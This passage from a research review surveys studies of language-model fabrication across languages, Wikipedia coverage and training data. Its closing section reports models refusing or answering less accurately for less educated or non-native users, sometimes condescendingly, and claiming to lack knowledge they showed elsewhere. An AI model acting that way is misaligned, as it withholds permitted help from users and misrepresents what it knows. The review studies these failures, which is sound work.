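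Research that does include non-binary people has looked at other questions. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary participants described ChatGPT's replies as condescending and stereotypical, and women in the study said its portrayals of non-binary people often focused too much on gender identity. These judgments about tone and stereotypes do not show whether a model gets facts about real non-binary people right. *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective* (2024) examined how well Catalan Wikipedia's categories help readers find articles that are not about men, and how Wikidata records gender, but it did not test a language model.

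## Does language change how often models fabricate?

Most of the tests described so far use English questions. When someone asks a chat assistant about Marie Curie in Swahili, the relevant facts are plentiful in the training text, though seldom in Swahili. A question in English about a folk dance that only the Bavarian Wikipedia describes properly concerns facts that are scarce in every language. Research on "multilingual hallucination" often doesn't distinguish these cases, but a model could handle one well and the other badly.

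### The language of the question

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, came closest to changing only the language of the question. They chose 485 well-known people, many of them American, who had Wikipedia articles in all 19 languages of the study. They asked six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23 families for a biography of each person in each language. They scored the replies with FActScore, in which a second model splits a biography into short statements and checks each one against a Wikipedia text. The score is the share of statements that the text supports. The remaining statements are either false or missing from the text, so the score doesn't directly measure the hallucination rate.

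The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They checked each biography against the English Wikipedia, after translating it, and against the Wikipedia in its own language. The average results for all six models were as follows:

| Language of question and reply | Statements per biography | Supported by English Wikipedia (%) | Supported by own-language Wikipedia (%) |
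|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource (e.g. Spanish, Japanese) | 73 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource (e.g. Turkish, Hindi) | 59 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource (e.g. Tamil, Swahili) | 34 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

When checked against English Wikipedia, an average English biography had roughly 59 supported statements and 23 unsupported ones, while one in a low-resource language had about 16 supported and 18 unsupported. The biography in the low-resource language had slightly fewer unsupported statements, but they made up more than half of its total.

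The models did better when Chataigner and colleagues asked in English for a biography written in another language. For low-resource languages, the share of supported statements rose from 47.6 to 56.9 percent, which suggests that the models had learned facts they did not produce when the request was in Swahili or Tamil. However, some of the rise could come from filtering, because the researchers discarded replies in the wrong language before scoring, and the discarded replies differed between the two kinds of request.

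Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such decline. They had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, and collected long answers from 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. A detector, itself a fine-tuned language model, compared each answer with the article and flagged the tokens it judged to be hallucinations. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.) Because detectors make mistakes, the researchers corrected the count:

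$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \times D}{R \times N}$$

*D* is the number of flagged tokens and *N* is the number of tokens in all the answers. *P* is the share of flags that are right, and *R* is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector catches. Suppose the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, is right about 80 of them, and usually catches half of the hallucinated tokens. The estimate is then 80 divided by 0.5, or 160 hallucinated tokens, a rate of 16 percent.

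Averaged over the 30 languages, the models' hallucination rates ranged from about 7 to 12 percent. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate (5.8 percent), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8 percent). A language's rate did not correlate with its share of Common Crawl or the number of articles in its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled well, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens, but the hallucinated share of tokens was no larger.

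In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) also found a gap between languages, using a test called MultiWikiQHalluA. They gave five models a Wikipedia article with each question, and the article contained the answer word for word. With Qwen3 14B, the share of answers containing at least one hallucinated token was 2 percent in English, 4 percent in German, 12 percent in Danish and 26 percent in Icelandic. With the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the share rose from 7 percent in English to 60 percent in Icelandic. Even for the best model, it was 18 percent in Icelandic.

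This test measures whether a model keeps to a text it is given, so it provides no evidence about parametric recall. A coverage gap can't directly explain the result, because the model had the article. The cause must be either the models' weaker command of Danish and Icelandic or a fault in the measurement.

### Why the results conflict

Chataigner and colleagues calculated their rates per factual statement, while ul Islam and colleagues calculated theirs per token, including tokens in introductions, general remarks and repetition. A vague answer can have a low rate per token because it states few facts that could be wrong. Ul Islam and colleagues note that they measured correctness, not how much of the relevant information an answer contained. If the models were vaguer in Sindhi than in Hebrew, that could account for some of the difference between the rates in the two languages.

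They also used different questions for each language. The Sindhi questions came from Sindhi articles and the Hebrew ones from Hebrew articles, and they used only articles with at least 2,000 characters and signs of collaborative editing. In a small edition, such articles may mostly concern subjects that every encyclopedia covers, which would make the questions easier. Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same people in every language. However, this limited their sample to people famous enough to have 19 articles, so their results provide little evidence about obscure subjects.

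*Tokenisation*, the splitting of text into tokens, also differs between languages. Tokenisation software is usually trained on text mostly in a few large languages, and it cuts unfamiliar words into more pieces. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of tokens at random. An answer with 10 tokens then has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag, and the same answer cut into 20 tokens has about an 18 percent chance. Thoresen and Smart warn that this may inflate their rates for smaller languages. This effect is unlikely to explain all of the Icelandic result, because if flags fell at random, Icelandic answers would need about 15 times as many tokens as English ones to raise the rate from 2 percent to 26 percent.

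The detectors are a more serious problem. Ul Islam and colleagues trained theirs on English examples machine-translated into the other languages, and they estimated its accuracy mainly on errors that GPT-4 had inserted. For five languages they also paid people to mark hallucinations in the same texts. The detector's labels matched these people's much less closely than they matched GPT-4's, although the final hallucination rates were similar either way (a correlation of 0.83). But the five languages were Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, which all have plenty of text online. No such check exists for small languages such as Sindhi, so the finding that they fare no worse is less secure. If the detector in the example above caught only a quarter of the real errors instead of half, the true rate would be 32 percent, not 16.

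Thoresen and Smart trained their detectors on false answers written by GPT-5 mini, and say the detectors may raise more false alarms in smaller languages. They published accuracy figures only for Danish and German, both about 90 percent. All five models had higher fabrication rates in Danish than in German, and a worse detector probably does not explain that gap. Without an accuracy figure for Icelandic, we can't tell whether a worse detector affected its results.

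A short reference article can make a model's true statements look fabricated. For example, a true statement about an actor's early career counts as unsupported if the Turkish article omits it. When Chataigner and colleagues checked the same biographies against each language's own Wikipedia instead of the English one, the share of supported statements fell by about 11 percentage points for high-resource languages and 13 for medium-resource ones. Short articles may not explain the whole drop, because the checking model, Mistral 7B, also had to process text in Turkish or Korean. The method is also noisy, since the two English figures in the table above differ by 1.5 points even though both come from comparing the same biographies with the same articles.

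When statements in every language are checked against the English Wikipedia, the gap between English and the low-resource languages is still 24 points. This is the best evidence that small and medium-sized open models get a larger share of their statements wrong in low-resource languages. The null result from ul Islam and colleagues is too uncertain to outweigh it. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models.

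### Facts recorded in one language

The people in Chataigner and colleagues' study were well documented in English, whatever language the question was in. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, facts that would have appeared in a model's training data in only one language. The researchers searched for Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question from the opening sentences of each article. Annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and added context for foreign readers where needed, so that "Survivor" became "the Israeli adaptation of Survivor". The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. A typical subject is Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt into German and had an article only in German.

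In their design, Goldman and colleagues explicitly assume that models were trained on the single existing article and that a language without an article has little other text on the subject.

Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models tested, answered 41.6 percent of the questions correctly in both the original language and translation. Of the questions it got right in the original language, it got 65 percent right in translation. These figures imply that it answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly in the original language. The other 35 percent of those answers, which it did not get right in translation, may include refusals as well as fabrications.

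Gemini 2.0 Flash had often stored a fact but could not recall it when the question was in a different language from the source article. Goldman and colleagues measured a success rate of 34.5 percent with the bare question, 41.4 percent when they named the article's language, and 47.4 percent when they gave its title in that language. The rate rose to 94.3 percent when they provided the article's text, still in its original language.

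In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 38.4 percent when the model reasoned in the language of the question to 59.3 percent with the best method that explored several languages. The model had no documents to consult. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025), Piratla, Jain and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy lost between languages to inconsistency. They argue that a model asked in another language still tends toward the right answer, but its replies vary more. Combining several replies raised the share of correct answers that stayed correct in another language by up to 12 percentage points. These results match Calderon and colleagues' finding that many failures on obscure subjects in English were failures to recall stored facts.

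A shared script does more than a shared language family to help a model recall in one language what it knows in another. Gemini 2.0 Pro lost none of its German knowledge when questioned in Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet, but it could produce in Japanese only 23.5 percent of what it knew in Portuguese. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five models that reason before answering, on ECLeKTic and on a similar set of questions about local knowledge. After adjusting for how well each model reads each language, the study found that a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. Neither belonging to the same language family nor asking in the source language itself made a significant difference.

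Names are one obstacle, because the name of a Serbian monastery looks quite different in Latin letters. When Bandarkar and colleagues placed the key name in its original spelling at the start of the model's reasoning, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the rest. The raw accuracy gap between these two groups of questions was 6 to 7 points, so the spelling of names explains only part of the gap. Some translated questions may also be harder because obscure names have no agreed spelling in another script.

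Newer models have not closed the gap. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked every question ten times in each language and estimated how much of a model's accuracy in the source language carried over to the others. On ECLeKTic, an average of 79 percent carried over between languages with the same script and 62 percent between languages with different scripts. For school mathematics the figures were 90 and 89 percent, which suggests that a difference in script affects factual recall much more than reasoning. More recent models carried over a larger share on mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions, but not on ECLeKTic.

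Larger models answer more of these questions, mainly because they have learned more facts. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 25.4 percent of ECLeKTic's translated questions, against 18.0 percent for gpt-oss-20b, but both kept about 82 percent of their source-language accuracy.

### When the smaller encyclopedia has more

In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test, WILOVA-QA, from facts that appear in a smaller edition but not in a larger one. They compared Cantonese articles with Mandarin ones and Bavarian articles with German ones. The German edition has about a hundred times as many articles as the Bavarian. They kept only pairs in which the Cantonese or Bavarian article was longer, about 5 percent of the Cantonese pairs and 4 percent of the Bavarian. They also excluded close translations, which made up about half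 of the Bavarian articles they inspected.

Annotators fluent in both varieties then wrote questions about details that appeared in the opening of the local article but not in the opening of its counterpart. This produced 294 questions in Mandarin, based on Cantonese articles, and 178 in German, based on Bavarian ones. The models answered them closed-book, then with the opening of the Mandarin or German article, then with the opening of the local one. The results for three of the six models, in percent of answers that another model judged correct, were as follows:

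| Source of the facts | Model | Closed-book | With Mandarin or German opening | With local opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | gpt-oss-120b | 20.4 | 32.7 | 89.5 |
| Cantonese | Qwen2.5 72B | 16.3 | 20.7 | 88.1 |
| Cantonese | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 9.5 | 69.4 |
| Bavarian | gpt-oss-120b | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.6 |
| Bavarian | Qwen2.5 72B | 17.4 | 20.2 | 81.5 |
| Bavarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2 | 18.5 | 62.4 |

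The models could read Cantonese and Bavarian well enough to use the supplied facts but could seldom recall them. Pei and colleagues also wrote 126 questions whose answers came after the opening of the local article. Supplying the opening made little difference for those questions, so the large gains in the table come from the facts themselves and not from a general reminder of the subject.

One question was about how the Hiatamadl, a folk dance of Austria and Bavaria, got its name. The Bavarian article traces the name to a song, "Koa Hiatamadl mog i net", which means roughly "I don't like shepherd girls". The opening of the German article mentions only that the dance is Alpine and popular. Without any text, Qwen2.5 72B answered that the name came from a dialect spoken around Vienna and meant something like "here we dance". Given the German opening, it translated "Hiat" as "hill" ("Hiata"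 means "shepherd") and "Madl" as "girl", and explained that a "dance of the hill girls" reflected the dance's Alpine origins. Given the Bavarian opening, it named the song.

Both wrong answers are fabrications, but the one based on the German article is arguably more convincing because the model worked a true detail from the article into a false etymology. The thin article didn't contain the answer, but it gave the model material for a better guess. This is a single example, and the test does not count fabrications separately.

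The low closed-book scores also lack a comparison group, because Pei and colleagues did not write similar questions about details that both editions contain. Those details might be hard to recall too. Many of the facts were also not exclusive to the smaller edition. When the annotators searched the full Mandarin and German articles rather than just the openings, they found answers to 32 percent of the Cantonese questions and 44 percent of the Bavarian ones.

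Questions about local subjects were no harder for the models than the others. Little more than a third of the articles concerned the regions where people speak Cantonese or Bavarian, and the rest covered subjects such as Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect. Pei and colleagues scored how closely each closed-book answer resembled the correct one. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 26.0 on local subjects for Cantonese and 26.9 for Bavarian, against 23.2 and 27.0 on all subjects. A general lack of information about Hong Kong or Bavaria thus can't explain the models' trouble with these questions, since a small edition's extra details about a foreign town were just as hard.

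Giving gpt-oss-120b both openings worked almost as well as giving it the local one alone. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested this more closely by giving models both articles and changing only the language of the question. They asked about facts that appeared in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali article but not in the English one. GPT-5.5 and four other large models found the fact about equally often in either language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English.

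Ki and colleagues then changed each fact in the English articles so that it conflicted with the original version. All eight models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original version 56 percentage points more often when asked in its language than when asked in English. If two editions disagree about a date, someone asking in Bengali and someone asking in English may therefore get different answers, each copied accurately from an article.

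## Is the missing article a cause or only a sign of obscurity?

A subject without a Wikipedia article usually also has little press coverage and few books or web pages about it. When a model does badly on these subjects, the missing article may be the cause, or it may only be a sign that hardly anyone has written about them. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that are scarce in Wikipedia tend to be scarce in larger training collections too, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. Researchers can separate them only by testing models on the few facts that are common in one source and rare in the other.

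One hypothesis is that models learn from the article itself, which gathers a subject's main facts in one place. Developers have also tended to repeat Wikipedia in training. If the hypothesis is right, a model should recall more about a person with an article than about someone who has no article but has the same amount of text written about them.

The article may instead only be a sign of how much text exists about a person. If so, a model would learn as much from a newspaper profile as from an encyclopedia entry of the same length, and the lack of an article would not make it more likely to fabricate details about a professor with 500 press mentions.

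Fabrication may also depend on *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The training text would determine which facts the model can recall, and post-training would determine whether it answers "I don't know" or invents something when recall fails. Two assistants built on the same text predictor could then have the same gaps in knowledge but very different fabrication rates. This could be true alongside either of the other hypotheses, which are about recall.

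### Subjects with and without an article

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,917 subjects that people mentioned in real conversations with a chatbot, from the Vietnam War to a driving school. About 52 percent had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph about each subject, and software checked every claim against pages from a Google search. Under their strict score, a reply succeeds only if those pages support all its claims, and a refusal counts as a failure. All eight models in this comparison scored lower on subjects without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops.

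The strict score magnifies small differences in the accuracy of individual claims. GPT-4o made about 27 claims per reply. If each claim had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, 25 percent of replies would be entirely right. At 93 percent, only 14 percent would be. Real errors cluster, so the effect is smaller in practice. More frequent refusals would also lower the score without any fabrication. Models without web search also did worse on rarer names, but Zhao and colleagues reported that result separately and did not compare equally rare subjects with and without a page.

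Part of the gap may come from how the claims were checked. When the researchers reviewed unsupported claims from three models by hand, 19 to 27 percent were not real mistakes, and such false alarms are probably more common for subjects with less coverage on the web. Cohere's Command R models also did worse on subjects without a page, even though they searched the web before answering, so missing training text can't fully explain their lower scores.

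Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, make a fairer comparison possible. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with whatever subjects its own articles linked to. Wikipedia covered 567 subjects in a random sample of 1,000. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and judged whether the evidence supported them, contradicted them or left them unsettled. It did this once with Wikipedia as evidence and once with 133 selected websites that did not include Wikipedia. The results, in percent of claims, were as follows (the middle row is a calculation from the published figures for the whole sample and for subjects without an article):

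| Subjects | Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a Wikipedia article | Wikipedia | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| With a Wikipedia article | Selected websites | 55.8 | 0.8 | 43.5 |
| Without a Wikipedia article | Selected websites | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

Subjects with a Wikipedia article seem to have an advantage of 11 percentage points when Wikipedia is the evidence for them and other websites are the evidence for the rest. The advantage disappears when the same websites are used for both groups.

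This result suggests that the article itself matters little, but GPT-5 mini chose the subjects. It was unlikely to pick a little-known biologist it had no information about, so the sample probably leaves out the people for whom a missing article matters most. The websites also had usable pages for only 72 percent of the subjects without an article, compared with 83 percent of those with one.

Saeed and Razniewski go too far in concluding that the model's weakness on obscure subjects is a problem of coverage, not hallucination. They base this on the evidence contradicting only about 1 percent of claims, but fabricated claims can also count as unsettled. If a model invented a childhood in Duluth for the biology professor, the claim would be unsettled because no website lists where she grew up. Among subjects with a Wikipedia article, the share of unsettled claims rose from 14 percent two links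 away from Bush to 43 percent six links away. The model may have invented more about the remote subjects, or their articles may have been too short to confirm true claims. Either way, whether an article exists is a crude measure of how much text a model had to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues' results also bear on post-training. Claude 3 Haiku declined to describe 27 percent of the subjects and GPT-3.5 only 3 percent. When they answered, the evidence supported 93.4 percent of Haiku's claims and 88.8 percent of GPT-3.5's. But on the 5,891 subjects that none of five leading models declined, the rate was 93.7 percent for both. Haiku's apparent advantage in accuracy came from declining harder subjects. The two models also learned from different text, so post-training may not fully explain the difference in refusals.

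### Changing what a model reads

Comparisons of existing models can't rule out every hidden difference between famous and obscure subjects, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They sampled 100 trivia questions at each level of coverage, deleted every relevant document from C4, a large collection of web text, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30 percent of C4. The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that had once had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only ever had a few. The experiment is good evidence that relevant training text causes recall, but the researchers deleted news stories, fan pages and reference articles alike, so it can't show which kind of text matters.

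*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports what happened when researchers removed Wikipedia alone. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, an open collection drawn from many sources, and then trained further models that each lacked one type of source. Scores on questions based on Wikipedia changed as follows:

| Source removed | Share of the text (%) | Change in score (points) |
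|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2 | −1.3 |
| Books | 7 | −3.5 |
| Legal documents | 9 | −2.7 |
| Common Crawl | 27 | −3.2 |

The results suggest that other sources contain most of what models learn from Wikipedia, although Wikipedia contributes about five times as much per word as Common Crawl. But removing legal documents hurt performance twice as much as removing Wikipedia, even though legal documents can't contain many answers to encyclopedia questions, so differences of this size may be largely chance. An average over all questions could also hide a large effect on obscure subjects, for which the Wikipedia article may be the only source.

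*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) similarly reports that extra training on English Wikipedia had "virtually no effect" on how well T5, an early Google model, answered questions. But accuracy improved when the training hid names and dates in Wikipedia sentences and made the model fill them in. A model can evidently be trained on an article without learning the facts that people later ask about.

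*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated exposure from fame by randomly choosing how often each item appeared in the training text. It inserted made-up biographies, trivia questions with answers, and passages from books and Wikipedia 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single insertion raised accuracy on the trivia questions. After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could supply a missing detail almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name.

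The same number of copies had less effect in a collection five times as large. An unchanged article should therefore have less effect on a model as training collections grow, unless developers repeat it more often. Models also forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

The study's book passages come closest to testing the effect of fame by itself. The smaller model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well when they appeared equally often, and the larger model was only slightly better on the popular ones. How often a model sees a text seems to matter much more than how famous its subject is, at least for repeating passages word for word. Wei and colleagues did not test whether a Wikipedia article teaches a model more than other text with the same facts. The best evidence that it does comes from the physicists whom Claude recognized more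 often after they gained Wikipedia pages, but they may have received other publicity at the same time.

A model can also fabricate less without learning anything new. Miao and Kearns repeated a random 5 percent of their synthetic biographies ten times near the end of a small model's training. False statements in its free writing fell by about 40 percent, although the monofact share stayed the same. Accuracy on direct questions about particular people barely changed. The model probably wrote more often about people whose facts it had already learned well, which would not help a user who asks about an obscure person. The method is also unreliable, since it increased fabrication in two GPT-2 models.

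*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more deliberate way to reduce invention. Researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities trained small models on text that software had generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In a fifth of the question-and-answer examples, the right response was to decline, correct the question or hedge. The researchers argue that without these examples the models would learn to always answer, because every other question came with a confident answer. They credit part of the models' factual precision to refusals on unfamiliar subjects. The models had no separate post-training, so the stage at which a model is trained on examples of declining may not matter, as long as it is trained on some.

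### Why medical codes don't fit the pattern

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* found a correlation of −0.04 between how often a concept appeared in hospital notes and how often models invented its code. Frequency therefore explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation in fabrication. If the amount of text determined recall, models should have fabricated least about the most common concepts.

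The phrases that most often led to nonexistent codes were everyday blood-test abbreviations such as MCV and RDW. These appear in many laboratory reports, but presumably rarely next to a SNOMED CT code.

The study counted only codes that do not exist. When it gave Claude Opus 4.6 the exact phrases to code, 45 percent of the codes were right, 14 percent did not exist, and 41 percent were real but did not match the reference. The correlation therefore leaves out about three-quarters of the wrong answers, though some of those may have been near misses. Frequency might predict the omitted answers better.

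Codes are also harder to recall than facts about people and places. Every digit has to be right, so a model with a 95 percent chance on each digit would get a nine-digit code right only 63 percent of the time. A person's name or career often hints at where they grew up, but nothing about anemia suggests the digits of its code. The last digit of each code is a check digit, calculated from the others by a fixed rule. In most tests, more than 99 percent of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. The models had apparently learned the format of the codes but not the codes themselves or the check-digit rule.

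Wei and colleagues' models memorized email addresses and long random identifiers differently from other details in the same biographies, even though exposure was equal. Because the kind of fact matters, the medical result is weak evidence about birthplaces or doctoral supervisors, but it is a good reason to count mentions of the fact as well as mentions of its subject.

### A test that could separate the hypotheses

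Testing this requires a model whose entire training text is public. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) used the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, and searched the Pile for the names of real and invented subjects. The median real subject appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, while the median invented subject appeared at most twice.

Searching for exact words misses many mentions of a subject. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that 41 percent of the key phrases in one set of trivia questions, and 55 percent in another, never occur word for word in the training text. One such phrase is "completion of tower of london". Software that links different wordings to the same subject does better. *LMEnt* (2025) provides such links for 400 million mentions of 7.3 million subjects, but it covers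 only Wikipedia, and a comparison would also need other text.

For each question, researchers would count the passages that mention the subject and how many of those also mention the answer. They would record how many of each come from Wikipedia, so that they could find pairs of subjects with equal totals where only one subject has an article. They would then post-train two copies of the same text predictor, one with examples of declining to answer and one without. Both would get an instruction like the one Robertson and colleagues used, which tells a model to say so if it doesn't know a subject well enough. The researchers would classify each reply as right, fabricated or declined, counting replies that express real doubt as declined, as Jung and Gonen did.

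Two equations would then separate knowledge from invention:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = a_0 + a_1 A + a_2 \ln(1+T) + a_3 F + a_4 R$$

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{fabricated}\mid\text{not right})}{P(\text{declined}\mid\text{not right})} = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 \ln(1+M) + b_3 F + b_4 R$$

*A* is 1 if the training text includes the subject's own Wikipedia article and 0 if not. *T* is the number of passages that contain both the subject and the answer, and *M* is the number that mention the subject. *T* and *M* enter as logarithms, as topic frequency does in Smith and colleagues' formula. *F* is a measure of fame that does not depend on the training text, such as a scholar's citations. *R* is 1 for the version trained to decline.

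The coefficient *a*₁ is positive if a model learns more from an article's passages than from the same number of other passages, and near zero if only the total amount of text, *T*, matters. *T* must include the passages from Wikipedia, because otherwise *a*₁ would be positive even if the model learned no more from an article than from any other page.

The post-training hypothesis predicts that the coefficient *b*₄ is strongly negative. A positive *b*₁ would mean that an article makes a model more likely to guess, perhaps by strengthening the internal signals that favor answering. An article could then increase both knowledge and fabrication. Suppose that with an article, the model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly instead of 20, but fabricates answers to 60 percent of the rest instead of 40 percent. Fabrications would rise from 32 to 42.

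The regression would still need accurate counts, which are hard to get. When Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of their relevant documents, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question. If *T* is inaccurate, *a*₁ will include part of the effect of the uncounted text, because subjects with articles tend to have more uncounted text. The article would then look important even if only total text mattered.

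Random assignment would avoid this problem. Researchers could take several thousand obscure subjects that have articles and randomly divide them into three groups. They would keep the first group's articles and delete the second group's from the training data, along with any copies on other websites. They would replace each of the third group's articles with ordinary prose of the same length that states the same facts. On average, the groups would be similarly well known and have similar amounts of other text about them. Comparing the first group with the second would show how a missing article affects fabrication, and comparing the first with the third would show whether an encyclopedia article has more effect than ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues have already carried out random insertions on this scale with models that academic groups can afford to train. Their larger model needed fewer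 copies to memorize a text, so the test should include at least two sizes of model.

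## Whose questions get less reliable answers?

Two people who use the same model can meet very different numbers of errors because they ask about different things. Let *t* be the share of someone's questions that concern thinly covered subjects. If the model's error rates on well-covered and thinly covered subjects are *e*<sub>well</sub> and *e*<sub>thin</sub>, the person's own error rate is

$$E = (1-t)\,e_{\text{well}} + t\,e_{\text{thin}}$$

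Suppose the model gets 10 percent of questions wrong on well-covered subjects and 40 percent wrong on poorly covered ones. Someone who asks about poorly covered subjects 10 percent of the time will get wrong answers to 13 percent of their questions, and someone who asks about them half the time will get wrong answers to 25 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the 30-point difference between well-covered and poorly covered subjects is about as large as the one Afolabi and colleagues found between American and Nigerian statistics.

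A group can also get less reliable answers to the same questions if a model responds differently depending on who seems to be asking or what language they use.

### Who asks about neglected subjects?

No published study appears to have measured *t* for the users of a general chatbot, but AI companies do publish figures on where their users are. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that use of its Claude chatbot in Singapore was 4.6 times the level expected from the country's working-age population, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. In a January 2026 update, Anthropic reported that income per person still explained much of the difference between countries.

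ChatGPT's users are more spread out across languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* classifies users by the language they write in most often, and most now write in a language other than English, according to Search Engine Journal. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi et al., 2025) cites an estimate that low- and lower-middle-income countries produced about 15 percent of traffic to search engines but 25 percent of traffic to AI chatbots.

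None of this shows which users ask about which topics. For example, a user in Lagos may want help with a computer program, and a user in London may want the history of a Yoruba kingdom.

A study by Björkegren and colleagues offers limited evidence of how many questions are thin. Over 17 months, 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent 40,350 queries to a WhatsApp chatbot. In a random sample of about 110 queries, only three named a person, place or organization in Sierra Leone. If 3 percent of questions were thin, the illustrative error rate would be 11 percent, barely above the minimum. But the chatbot answered only questions about education, and a question can be local without naming any of these, so the share for a general assistant is probably higher.

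When people ask about local subjects, they may also ask in a language the model handles badly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, describes a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models were accurate about the United States but much less accurate about Ethiopia when the questions were in Amharic. Both the subject and the language changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but an Ethiopian user would often face both problems.

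### The same question from different people

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) compares how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answer the same questions for different users. The models were given 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions, all multiple-choice. Except in a control condition, each question came after a short biography of the supposed user. The biographies varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin.

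On questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The evidence was weaker on the science questions, where Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users but GPT-4's small drops could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Country mattered less than education. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians on both tests, but it did better for both Chinese users and the American man than with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences by country. With less educated users, including Americans, accuracy fell in most comparisons.

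Claude refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent in the control condition. The researchers judged 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. Refusals counted against accuracy, so part of Claude's drop came from withholding answers it gave to others. GPT-4 almost never refused, so its lower accuracy on the misconception questions came from choosing wrong answers. It didn't fabricate those answers, since they were among the options it was given.

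The study's main weakness is its biographies. A language model wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they may be caricatures. Few real users introduce themselves before asking a science question. But assistants that remember past conversations may have stored similar details, and *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of race, gender and age in a person's writing also changed answers about medicine, law and government benefits.

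Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test on six models, some of them newer. They put a description of a randomly chosen person before each factual question and told the models to answer objectively. The table shows the percentage of right answers without and with the description, for four of the models:

| Model | Popular trivia | Harder short facts | Biomedical research |
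|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6 → 60.0 | 12.2 → 5.1 | 40.2 → 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 → 92.3 | 31.5 → 31.4 | 53.2 → 44.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1 → 88.3 | 22.2 → 19.7 | 49.4 → 45.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.3 → 93.3 | 29.1 → 27.3 | 45.1 → 41.8 |

The large drops for Claude 3 Sonnet had mostly disappeared in the later models, except on biomedical questions. In 868 of 2,000 cases where the description of the user changed whether the answer was right, the model responded that it lacked knowledge it had shown without the description. When the user was described as a professional swimmer from Colombia, one model replied that it had no relevant knowledge about who invented the hovercraft.

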